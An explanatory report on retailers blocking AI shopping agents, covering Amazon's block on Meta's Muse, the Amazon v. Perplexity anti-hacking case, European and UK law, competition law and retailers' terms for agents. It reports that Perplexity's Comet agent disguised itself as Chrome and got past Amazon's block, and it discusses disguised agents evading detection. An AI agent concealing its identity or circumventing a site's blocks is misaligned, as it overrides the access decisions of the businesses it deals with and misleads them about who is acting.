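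The retailer can also penalise the account holder by issuing a warning, restricting the account or closing it. A customer whose account is closed may lose any stored credit and the order history needed for a return. The threat of a penalty can discourage people from using agents even if the retailer detects few of them, because no customer can be sure of going unnoticed. These penalties also do the most harm when imposed by mistake. Someone with a privacy browser and a new address could lose an account without ever having used an agent.

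### Amazon's block on Muse

Meta launched its Muse agent on 8 September 2026. Muse runs in a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and can buy things once its user authorises the purchase, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon asked Meta to exclude Amazon's shop from Muse, and Meta declined. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) indicates that Amazon asked more than once.

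Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent on Sunday 20 September. People who tried to shop there with Muse saw a pop-up that read in part: "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". Two days later Muse was the top app in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026).

*Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant* (Gruber, 2026) quotes the reasons Amazon gave Bishop for the block. Amazon said that Meta hadn't told it Muse would enter its store, that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details, which Amazon considered a privacy and security risk. Amazon also repeated its 2025 statement about Comet almost word for word, including the comparison of shopping agents to food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants.

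Meta said at launch that Muse could not directly access a user's password or payment details. The system keeps login details in secure storage that the model can't access. TechSpot found that Amazon's description partly contradicted this, but both can be true, because Meta stores the details, which is what Amazon objects to, and the model can't read them. This design should prevent a malicious web page from making the model reveal a password, but it wouldn't protect customers if someone broke into Meta's storage.

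Amazon's complaint about identification is only partly accurate. Amazon blocked Muse, so it could recognise at least some of the agent's visits without a label. Amazon has not explained how, though an agent that runs in one company's cloud should be easier to spot than one that runs on customers' laptops. A label would also have done little to help Meta, because Amazon had asked Meta to stay off its site altogether.

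Meta replied that a site that blocks a personal agent also turns away the customer using it, according to *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents* (Neely, The Verge, 2026). Gruber similarly argued that Amazon wouldn't stop a human assistant from buying something for an employer, and probably couldn't. But he also thought it normal for a company to cut off software it hadn't authorised, and suspected that Meta does the same on Instagram and Facebook. The comparison with a human assistant is stronger for a single order than for Muse as a whole, because an assistant works for one household, whereas Meta could collect data on purchases from millions of customers.

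TechSpot reported on 25 September that Amazon was working to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well as Meta. By mid-October, users were reporting that xAI's Grok, Instinct and OpenAI's agent Dots couldn't use Amazon either, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Those accounts come from individual posts, and users usually can't tell why their agent failed. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists deliberate blocks, security measures and systems that mistake an agent for a scraper as possible causes. Outside retail, Delta Air Lines and JPMorgan Chase have confirmed that they block agents on purpose.

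Meta made agreements with Walmart, Best Buy, Gap, Sephora and other retailers. On 21 October Walmart announced that it would admit outside agents, each with its own profile in the customer's account and a spending limit set by the customer. Amazon was still blocking Muse on 3 December, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Even without Amazon, Muse by then accounted for more than half of the agent orders that Forter counted on its network.

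### What the traffic figures count

Cheq, Forter and commercetools, whose counts of agents appeared earlier, all sell to retailers and benefit if retailers see agents as a large and growing concern. Angelo noted that agents made up only a small share of the traffic even after the hundredfold rise that Cheq recorded.

Vendors' counts also depend on how well they can detect agents. They count an agent that passes for a person as a person, so the true number of agents may be higher. A rise can mean that more agents are visiting, that the vendor has become better at recognising them, or both. Forter first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, about two weeks after the launch. Perhaps nobody had used it at a shop on Forter's network before then, or Forter couldn't yet recognise it.

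No independent study appears to have measured how accurately large retailers detect AI agents, or how many customers they block by mistake. A researcher can send known agents to a shop and count how many get through. To count wrongly blocked customers, the researcher would also need the shop's records and some way of knowing who was behind each visit. The public evidence of mistakes consists of complaints and press reports, which don't show how common the mistakes are.

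### What a small error rate costs

An example with invented numbers shows why the missing error rate matters. Suppose a shop receives a million visits, 1% of them from undeclared agents, and blocks every visitor its detector flags. On a strict setting, the detector catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 0.5% of the people. On a lenient setting, it catches 70% of the agents and wrongly flags 0.05% of the people.

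Suppose also that 3% of all visits would have led to an order, and that the shop is the one with high advertising income from the earlier example. The shop then loses $5 for each human order it wrongly refuses. It gains $2 per order by blocking a disguised agent, because it earns $3.50 on average when it blocks the agent and $1.50 when it serves the agent.

| Share of visits by agents | Setting | Agents refused | People refused | Gain from refusing agents | Loss from refusing people |
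|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Strict | 9,500 | 4,950 | $570 | $743 |
| 1% | Lenient | 7,000 | 495 | $420 | $74 |
| 0.1% | Strict | 950 | 4,995 | $57 | $749 |
| 0.1% | Lenient | 700 | 500 | $42 | $75 |

When agents make up 1% of visits, the lenient setting makes money and the strict one loses money, although it catches more agents. At 0.1%, both settings lose money. In the earlier calculation, which assumed perfect detection, the number of agents did not affect the retailer's best choice. With an imperfect detector, blocking can be a poor choice while agents are rare but a good one when they become common.

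The retailer can reduce the loss by showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. If nine in ten of the wrongly flagged people solved it and carried on shopping, the retailer would lose about $74 on them at the strict setting instead of $743. But some agents would also get through, because their users would be there to solve it.

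## Whether the law backs a retailer that blocks agents

A US retailer is generally free to block agents from its own site, but a court is less certain to help if an agent gets past the block. So far, the courts' decisions have depended mainly on whose computer sends the agent's requests.

In August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, held that Perplexity had probably not broken the federal anti-hacking law when its Comet browser shopped on Amazon for customers. It was the first US appeals court to apply that law to AI agents. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to allow Comet on its site, and Amazon can still sue on other grounds.

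### From the complaint to the injunction

After Perplexity got past Amazon's block on Comet in August 2025, Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. According to Amazon's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, he did not deny that the agent was entering Amazon's store without identifying itself.

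Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorised computer access, and under California's equivalent. It repeated its demands that Perplexity identify the agent and respect Amazon's limits. In the complaint, Amazon compared Perplexity to an intruder who uses "code rather than a lockpick", as excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025).

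Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the case is decided. To get one, a company must show that it will probably win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. The balance of hardship and the public interest must also favour the order. Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, though she thought the question was close.

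Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that her order covered the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Comet's agent could still have read public kettle pages, but not ordered a kettle through a shopper's account. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order on 16 March, a day before it was due to take effect, and kept it on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

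### What passes between Comet and Amazon

The appeal depended on how Comet works. The judges thought the clearest description came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Perplexity. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) divides Comet into three parts. The browser runs on the shopper's computer, as does the agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant. The AI systems that choose the agent's actions run on Perplexity's servers.

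When a shopper asks Comet to buy a kettle, the parts work together as follows:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the shopper's request.
3. Perplexity's servers choose the next action, such as clicking a button, and send the instruction back.
4. The Assistant carries out the action in the browser, which then sends any new request to Amazon.

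Amazon's servers therefore exchange messages only with the shopper's browser. Perplexity's servers never receive the shopper's password, according to EFF, but they can still receive the contents of an account page if the Assistant sends them a screenshot of it.

### Where Amazon's hacking claim failed

SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) sets out what Amazon had to prove under the CFAA. Perplexity must have:

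1. intentionally accessed a computer;
2. done so without authorisation, or gone beyond the authorisation it had;
3. obtained information as a result;
4. obtained it from a "protected computer", a term that covers practically any computer connected to the internet;
5. caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The three-judge appeals panel decided on 4 August that Amazon would probably fail on the first point. It found that Perplexity did not communicate with Amazon's servers directly, then considered whether Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to enter them. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the panel held that the Assistant is neither. It concluded that the shopper entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

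The Assistant is a tool, but it could be the shopper's or Perplexity's. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the shopper might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. The panel answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions do not, by themselves, amount to entering those computers.

The panel relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, for the meaning of "access". A Georgia police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. It described access as entering a computer system or a part of one, such as a folder. Under that definition, Perplexity resembles someone who directs a visitor around a building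 without going in.

### Power Ventures and BrandTotal

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's information from several social networks, with their permission, and sent promotional messages through their Facebook accounts. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its network addresses, but Power Ventures continued. The court held that the users' permission was no longer enough to authorize access once Facebook had refused.

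Like Power Ventures, Perplexity had its users' permission, received a clear refusal and got past a block. The panel distinguished the two cases because *Power Ventures* was mostly about authorisation. The earlier court had assumed, without examining the point, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. Because Amazon couldn't show that Perplexity had accessed its computers, the panel didn't need to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the customer's consent.

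The other comparison was *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court decision. BrandTotal offered a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to a user's computer, and the court found that this version did not access Facebook's servers. The Assistant does more, since it clicks buttons and can place orders. But in both cases the toolmaker's own servers had no direct contact with the website, and the law firm Ropes & Gray considers that decisive.

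### The California statute, and the risk to shoppers

California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act defines access more broadly than the federal courts do, to include instructing a computer, communicating with it or causing input to it. The Act also covers a person who causes someone else's access. The panel nevertheless held that Amazon's state and federal claims must have the same outcome, because both depended on who accessed the computer or caused the access, and that was the shopper.

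This is the panel's least convincing step. When Perplexity's model chooses a button and the Assistant clicks it, Perplexity has arguably caused input to Amazon's servers, even if the message comes from the shopper's laptop. The shopper started the sequence by asking for a kettle, but that doesn't rule out Perplexity as a cause, because two parties can cause the same event.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused. The CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so a broad reading in Amazon's lawsuit would also broaden the crime. If Perplexity's access were unlawful, a shopper who asked Comet to buy a kettle might be guilty of aiding it. The panel thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for this.

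Amazon's case was also weak on the other requirements for an injunction. It argued that the Assistant gave customers a worse shopping experience, but the panel thought customers would blame the Assistant, which they had chosen to use. The panel found limited evidence of security risks. It concluded that the public interest favoured Perplexity because an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

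### How strong each side's case is

Amazon's best argument is that Perplexity, rather than the shopper, controls the agent. When a shopper asks for a kettle under $40, Perplexity's servers may choose every click that follows. In December 2025 Amazon told the district court that the agent does the sending and receiving and exists on Perplexity's system, even if it works through a user's computer, according to MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025).

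This argument has some force, because criminals often attack a company through computers they have taken over, and nobody would say that the owners of those computers broke in. The route a message takes therefore can't by itself determine who accessed a system. But Comet differs from such an attack because the shopper chose the software, set the task and was entitled to use the account.

Amazon can also argue that it needs to know who is using its customers' accounts, and that a company that hides its agent and evades a block shouldn't benefit from doing so. Amazon later called Comet "uniquely reckless" in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. However, recklessness matters less to a CFAA claim than to a negligence claim. Liability under the statute depends on who entered and whether they had authorisation, so a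 careful agent could violate it as easily as a careless one.

Perplexity's best argument is that a developer shouldn't be treated as a hacker because of what customers do with its software. EFF warned that under Amazon's theory, a website could forbid password managers or the screen readers that blind people use, since these also change how someone uses a page. In 2020, Facebook threatened the developers of a small alternative browser under anti-hacking laws.

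EFF also argued that most Amazon pages are public. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ probably did not violate the CFAA by copying public LinkedIn profiles, even after LinkedIn told it to stop, because the profiles had no login barrier. This ruling helps an agent that compares kettles on public pages, but does little for one that opens the shopper's order history or pays with a stored card. The injunction in the Amazon case covered only password-protected areas.

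The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that, under Amazon's theory, a company could turn lawful conduct into a crime by sending a letter refusing access. They feared that companies would use such letters against journalists and researchers. They cited a survey of 167 academics and researchers that found more than 100 studies of the social network X had been cancelled, stalled or redirected. More than half of those interviewed mentioned a fear of being sued.

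The brief also said that a service acting with a user's consent "stands in the user's shoes", citing *Power Ventures*. That decision supports the point only for the period before Facebook objected. The court treated Power Ventures' access after the objection as an intrusion, even though the users still consented. The brief is persuasive about the danger of letting websites define crimes, but *Power Ventures* had already given them some of that power, and the panel left that power in place.

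### What the ruling leaves open

The panel limited its holding to "access" under the anti-hacking laws and to the Assistant's interactions with Amazon as shown by the evidence at that point. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The panel added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its users accept. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in comments below McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

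On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw (2026) reported. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The lawsuit then continued in the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reported that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement is that those servers never contact Amazon's, Amazon is challenging the fact on which the ruling rests, and the district court could reach a different result without disagreeing with the appeals court about the law.

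Unless it gets an extension, Amazon has until 9 December 2026, 90 days after the refusal, to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. By early December there appeared to be no report of such a request or of a decision on the amended complaint.

### An agent in the developer's cloud

An agent that runs in the developer's cloud, such as Meta's Muse, sends its requests to the shop from the developer's computers. Perplexity was protected because its agent's requests did not come from its own computers, so Ropes & Gray warns that a developer whose agent contacts a website directly may get a different result.

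The developer could still argue that the shopper is the one who accesses the shop, using a rented computer. In a similar US copyright case in 2008, another federal appeals court held that customers of the cable company Cablevision made the copies stored on its remote video recorders, because the customers pressed the button. But the comparison weakens as the agent makes more of the decisions, because a customer who presses "record" selects one programme, whereas a shopper who asks for a good kettle leaves most of the choices to the model.

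If a court found that the developer did access the shop, *Power Ventures* would be the closest precedent. The shopper's permission would probably not protect the developer after the retailer had clearly refused access, at least on pages behind a login.

| | Agent on the shopper's computer | Agent in the developer's cloud | Crawler reading public pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that contacts the shop | Shopper's | Developer's | Developer's |
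| Who accesses the shop | Shopper, under *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Probably the developer, but untested | Developer |
| Login barrier | For account pages and stored cards | For account pages and stored cards | None |
| Likely effect of a refusal under the CFAA | None on the developer | Makes access to the account unauthorised | None, under *hiQ* |

The shop would still have to prove a loss of $5,000, which can be difficult even for a large company. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by having another company obtain fares from Ryanair's site. In January 2025 the judge set the verdict aside because Ryanair hadn't proved enough loss. Courts count the cost of investigating and responding to an intrusion, but may not count sales or advertising income that a company loses for other reasons.

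Two agents could buy the same kettle from the same shop with the same customer's permission, but only one developer might be liable, depending on where the agents run. This gives developers a reason to move agents onto shoppers' own computers, where shops find them hardest to detect.

### Contract claims against developers

A retailer whose terms forbid agents can sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who accepted those terms. The shopper usually accepted them when opening an account. The agent's developer may have accepted them too. Perplexity, for example, managed its own Amazon accounts in 2024, so Amazon can argue that Perplexity agreed to the terms then. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court held a company to a website's terms that it had never clicked to accept, because it kept using the site's data while knowing the terms.

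In *hiQ*, LinkedIn failed to stop the copying through the CFAA but later succeeded with a contract claim. The district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in 2022, when both companies agreed to a judgment that awarded LinkedIn $500,000 and permanently barred hiQ from continuing the copying, as Ropes & Gray notes.

A retailer could also claim that the developer induced shoppers to break their contracts with the retailer. It would have to show that the developer knew of the contract and either meant to cause a breach or knew that one was nearly certain to follow. A letter from the retailer would help prove what the developer knew. This claim suits agents that run on shoppers' computers, because the developer can be responsible even if the shopper counts as the one who used the site.

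Proving damages is harder. Amazon would have to show what it lost when Comet ordered a kettle that the shopper might otherwise have ordered themselves. It could claim lost advertising revenue, but nobody knows which ads that shopper would have clicked. A court order to stop would be more useful to Amazon than damages.

### Trespass, and the ticket-bot case

Before websites commonly used the CFAA against bots, they used an old tort called trespass to chattels, which covers interference with another person's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), the auction comparison company Bidder's Edge was sending eBay about 100,000 requests a day. It continued after eBay refused permission and blocked many of its addresses. The requests made up at most about 1.5% of eBay's traffic, but a California district court ordered the company to stop, partly because eBay's servers might perform worse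 if other companies did the same.

The California Supreme Court made claims of trespass to computers harder to win in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Intel sued for trespass after a former employee sent critical emails to thousands of its staff. The court rejected the claim because the emails neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. It accepted that a website's owner could sue over a crawler that threatened to overload the site.

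Shopping agents rarely put that much load on a retailer's servers. If each agent opens thirty pages to buy a kettle, agents would have to make about 3,300 purchases a day to match Bidder's Edge's requests, and a modern retailer's servers handle far more traffic than eBay's did in 2000. A small shop that thousands of agents visited at once would have a better claim than Amazon.

*Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* (2007) is closer to Amazon's situation. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to get past Ticketmaster's human-verification tests and buy tickets in bulk. A California district court ordered RMG to stop, on grounds that included copyright, breach of contract and the federal ban on circumventing technical protection for copyrighted works. The court did not base the order on the CFAA claim, because Ticketmaster hadn't shown that RMG caused it $5,000 of loss.

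Goldman, in his comments on McCarthy's article, asks whether Ticketmaster would have had to pursue the brokers instead of RMG under the *Perplexity* reasoning. But he also suggests that *RMG* may show how Amazon could win on other grounds. As he understands the facts, RMG relayed purchase requests through its own network addresses to avoid blocks, which would make it more directly involved than Perplexity was on the appeal record.

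The ban on circumvention could matter for agents that defeat a shop's technical barriers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists it among the claims the panel didn't reach. Product descriptions and photographs can be copyrighted, but a barrier around a checkout doesn't obviously protect copyright. Amazon would have to persuade a court that it does.

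### Claims against shoppers

If the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon could in theory sue the shopper. *Van Buren* would be an obstacle to an anti-hacking claim under the CFAA, because a customer with a valid password is entitled to enter the account. Using an agent may break Amazon's terms, but IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that after *Van Buren* the CFAA doesn't cover breaches of contract.

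A contract claim would be easier to prove but hardly worth bringing. The loss on one kettle is a few dollars at most, and a retailer that sued its own customers would probably lose more in goodwill than it recovered. It can close the customer's account instead, which costs less than suing.

Goldman thinks giving website terms full legal force and giving them none are both unattractive. If every website's terms had full force, people who hadn't read them could incur serious liability for doing ordinary things. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and website operators need legal support against hostile automated traffic.

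### Database rights and contracts in the EU and UK

European law gives the makers of some databases a right that US law lacks. Under the EU's Database Directive of 1996, a maker who has invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data can stop others from taking a substantial part of it, or from repeatedly taking small parts that add up to the same harm. The UK kept a similar right after Brexit, but the UK and the EU no longer protect new databases made in each other's territory.

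The EU's database right protects investment in gathering data, but not in creating it. The EU's Court of Justice made this distinction in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), which concerned lists of runners in horse races. A shop creates its own prices, so they may not be protected. A marketplace that collects and checks thousands of sellers' listings has a better claim.

An agent that reads a few dozen pages to buy one kettle takes very little of the catalogue, so it is much less likely to infringe than a crawler that copies the whole catalogue. A chatbot that sends every shopper's question to the shop's search engine might also infringe. In *Innoweb v. Wegener* (2013), the Court of Justice ruled against a service that passed its users' searches to a car-advertising site in real time, because users no longer needed to visit the site.

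A later decision, *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021), added that the copying must threaten the database maker's ability to recover its investment. Under this test, a marketplace could argue that advertising pays for its catalogue and that agents take that income away, while a developer could point to the orders its agents bring.

European law also limits what contracts can forbid. The maker of a protected, publicly available database can't use a contract to stop a lawful user from taking insubstantial parts of it. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that this limit doesn't apply to a database that has no protection under the Database Directive. A website with weaker rights in its data may therefore have more freedom to restrict copying by contract. The limit covers only the taking of data, so even a shop with a protected catalogue could probably still forbid software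 from placing orders.

Robots.txt may have more legal effect on crawlers in the EU than in the United States. An EU copyright exception lets companies copy lawfully accessible material for automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved its rights. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable, and a robots.txt rule may qualify. The exception is less relevant to an agent placing an order, which doesn't need to collect copies.

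The panel's reasoning might also fail in a British court. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make a computer perform any function with intent to secure access that one knows is unauthorised. Perplexity's instructions make the shopper's computer perform a function, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to show that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was unauthorised and that Perplexity knew it, and the customer's right to use the account would complicate both points. No British court appears to have decided such a case involving a shopping agent.

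### When a dominant shop excludes rival agents

A dominant retailer that blocks agents may break competition law. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, as summarised in Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). US law seldom requires even a dominant company to deal with its competitors, though European law does so somewhat more readily.

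The EU and the UK both prohibit the abuse of a dominant position. A shop with many close competitors isn't dominant and can refuse agents. For a dominant shop, the traditional test comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's delivery service. The Court of Justice held that a refusal would be abusive only if the service was indispensable, the refusal would eliminate competition and the owner had no objective justification. An agent developer would struggle to meet this test, since an agent barred from Amazon can buy a kettle at many other shops.

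The Court relaxed the test for some digital platforms in February 2025. Google had refused to make Android Auto work with an app for finding electric-car chargers. Android Auto lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen. The Court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for other companies to use, a refusal can be abusive even if access isn't indispensable. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must make access possible within a reasonable time and may charge a fair price.

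Whether this helps shopping agents depends on how open a court considers Amazon's shop to be. Amazon opened it to outside sellers, but not to outside software that buys on customers' behalf. If a court considered the shop open enough, Amazon would have to support its security objections with evidence and explain why its own assistant may do things there that rival agents may not.

A regulator has already acted in a related dispute over access for AI services. In December 2025, before finishing its investigation, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that excluded rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp. The case concerned a messaging service, so it sets no rule for retailers.

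The EU's Digital Markets Act has applied to Amazon's marketplace since the European Commission designated it in September 2023, without any need to prove dominance in each case. Under the Act, Amazon must give customers, and companies they authorise, continuous access to the data those customers generate. An agent developer could use this rule to obtain a shopper's purchase history, which Amazon's chief executive has said outside agents lack. The rule wouldn't give the agent a right to place orders.

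In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority can set rules of conduct for companies it designates as having strategic market status in a digital activity. Its first designations, in October 2025, covered Google and Apple. To require a shop to admit shopping agents, the authority would have to make a designation that covers the shop and then set a separate rule about access.

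## What retailers' terms demand of agents

The appeals court that ruled for Perplexity left Amazon free to regulate agents through the terms its users accept. Other retailers can do the same, and their terms differ. eBay forbids agents it hasn't approved, while Amazon's terms allow any agent that identifies itself, until Amazon asks it to stop. Walmart, Shopify and Home Depot each set their own conditions.

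### Banned, approved or allowed

eBay's user agreement prohibited robots, scrapers and "other automated means" of access long before it mentioned AI, unless eBay had given express permission. The version in force since 20 February 2026 keeps that rule and adds examples: "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots, or any end-to-end flow" that tries to place orders without human review. (An LLM is a large language model.) Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the two versions together, and the comparison suggests that the change banned little that eBay had previously allowed. But it made the rule harder to overlook, especially as eBay emailed its customers about it. EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* reported that eBay had already added buy-for-me agents to its robots.txt file the previous autumn.

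Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) have a separate section on agents, covering any software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone else. An agent may access the site if it identifies itself, follows a list of technical rules and Amazon hasn't told it to stay away. Amazon can still limit any agent at its sole discretion. The identification rule remains in the version dated 14 August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use*, a page from a service that archives companies' terms. Once Amazon had asked Perplexity and Meta to keep their agents out, those agents had no permission under the terms, even if they identified themselves.

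Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced terms for AI agents in October, together with the company's Agent Gateway. In *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, Rijo (2026) reports that the gateway is an early, invitation-only programme and that Walmart will block agents that break the terms.

In July 2025 Shopify added a notice to the robots.txt files of the shops that other businesses run on its platform. The notice barred scraping, buy-for-me agents and any process that completed a payment without a final review step, and it directed developers to Shopify's own checkout software. eBay later used very similar wording. However, a notice in robots.txt isn't a contract, and Shopify has since welcomed Muse. Research by PSE Consulting in September 2025, cited in PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March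 4 deadline* (2026), found Shopify more permissive than Amazon towards automated visitors.

Home Depot's chief information officer, Angie Brown, said the company would admit agents that identify both themselves and the customer they act for, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). Home Depot was discussing with Meta how Muse should do this.

The table compares these rules. A dash marks a point that the retailer's stated rule on agents doesn't address, although its general terms may.

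| | eBay | Amazon | Walmart | Shopify (notice of July 2025) | Home Depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Banned without permission | Allowed until Amazon objects | Gateway by invitation | Buy-for-me agents banned | Allowed if identified |
| Must the agent declare itself? | — | Yes, in every request | Yes, in the gateway | — | Yes, and identify its customer |
| Must a person review the order? | Unclear | No | Customer approves each order or sets a spending limit | Yes, before payment | — |
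| Limits on data | No automated collection without permission | No collecting of listings or prices | No scraping or AI training, under general terms | No scraping | — |
| Who pays for mistakes? | — | Account holder | Unsettled | — | — |
| Penalty | Restricted or closed account, under general terms | Blocking, cancelled orders, closed account | Blocking | — | — |

### What an agent must disclose

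Amazon requires each agent to put "Agent/" and its name in the user-agent string of every request. A browser agent that shares Chrome with a shopper would therefore have to change the string whenever it takes over. The agent must also answer truthfully if a page asks whether it is a person. It may not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing, complete a CAPTCHA or get around a block. Amazon says Comet broke the user-agent rule when it presented itself as Chrome in August 2025, less than three months after the date on these terms.

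The CAPTCHA rule doesn't cover a shopper who solves the puzzle and then hands the browser back to the agent, because the agent hasn't completed it. Amazon could argue that the agent is using the shopper's answer to conceal itself, but that argument would be weak if the agent labeled its requests properly.

Home Depot also asks agents to name the customer, because a label that identifies the software doesn't reveal who is placing the order. A shop that knows the customer can act against one fraudster without blocking the agent's other users. How much privacy shoppers lose depends on when the agent has to disclose the name. Shops that deliver goods already learn the buyer's name at checkout, but people can browse anonymously before then. If Home Depot required the name on the first page, people who browse through an agent would lose that anonymity.

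### Two purchases under eBay's "human review" wording

eBay's list of three examples ends with the words "without human review", which could limit all three or only the last. If they limit only the last, eBay objects to every bot driven by a language model, even if a person approves each order. Otherwise, it objects only to those that buy without human review.

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a kettle under $40. The agent chooses an eBay listing and sends the shopper a summary with a photograph, the price and the delivery date. The shopper taps "approve", and the agent places the order. The summary left out the seller's rating and a line in the description about a missing lid. eBay's wording doesn't make clear whether a person must review the listing itself or whether the agent's summary is enough.

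In the second purchase, the shopper reads a listing carefully and tells the agent to buy that kettle if the price falls below $35. The price falls three days later, at night, and the agent buys. This shopper examined the goods more closely than the first one did, but nobody looked at the order when the agent placed it, and the seller may have raised the postage or changed the description by then. eBay's own automatic bidding works similarly. A buyer chooses an item and a maximum price, and eBay's software makes the bids.

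The first purchase more plausibly counts as having had human review, because a person approved the actual order. But both purchases probably need eBay's permission. The examples only illustrate a ban on "other automated means" of access, and an agent that opens listings and presses buttons is automated even if a person checks its work. So a shopper can't safely assume that approving an order satisfies eBay's terms. The phrase "human review" is more useful as a clue to which agents eBay is likely to approve or pursue.

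A clear requirement for review would inconvenience few people at present. 虎嗅网's *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026) reports a Gartner survey in which only 11% of consumers would let AI decide on low-risk everyday purchases, while 31% would let it narrow the choice.

### What an agent may keep or reuse

An agent has to copy some product data to compare two kettles. Amazon's licence for personal use of its shop excludes "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices", as well as the use of robots and similar data-gathering tools. Read literally, these exclusions forbid an agent from noting Amazon's price and comparing it with Walmart's, even if the agent has identified itself as Amazon requires. The section on agents in Amazon's terms would then permit very little. A court might give that section priority because it is more specific, but Amazon hasn't resolved the conflict.

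The licence also forbids copying account information for the benefit of a third party. This could affect an agent that sends screenshots of past orders to its developer's servers. If the developer deletes each image once the model has chosen the next click, the copying mainly benefits the shopper. If the developer keeps the images to train later models or build a profile of the shopper, the developer also benefits, and Amazon has a much stronger objection.

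Amazon separately bars anyone from using AI-generated content from its services to develop language models or other machine-learning systems. That content would include the answers its own shopping assistant writes. Walmart's general terms go further and prohibit the use of its materials for AI training, according to ConductAtlas' *Walmart Terms of Use*. Those terms also let Walmart train AI on the reviews, photos and ideas that customers submit, but bar outside developers from copying reviews off the site for the same purpose.

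### Mistakes and penalties

If an agent orders ten kettles instead of one, the shopper must pay for them under Amazon's terms, which make the shopper responsible for "all activities that occur under your account or password". The shopper can return the extra nine under the usual rules. The terms make no exception for a deceived agent. Amazon doesn't promise that product descriptions are accurate, so the shopper could be responsible for an order even if a false listing on Amazon's own site misled the agent. If Amazon itself sells the product, the only remedy the terms offer for a wrong description is to return the item unused.

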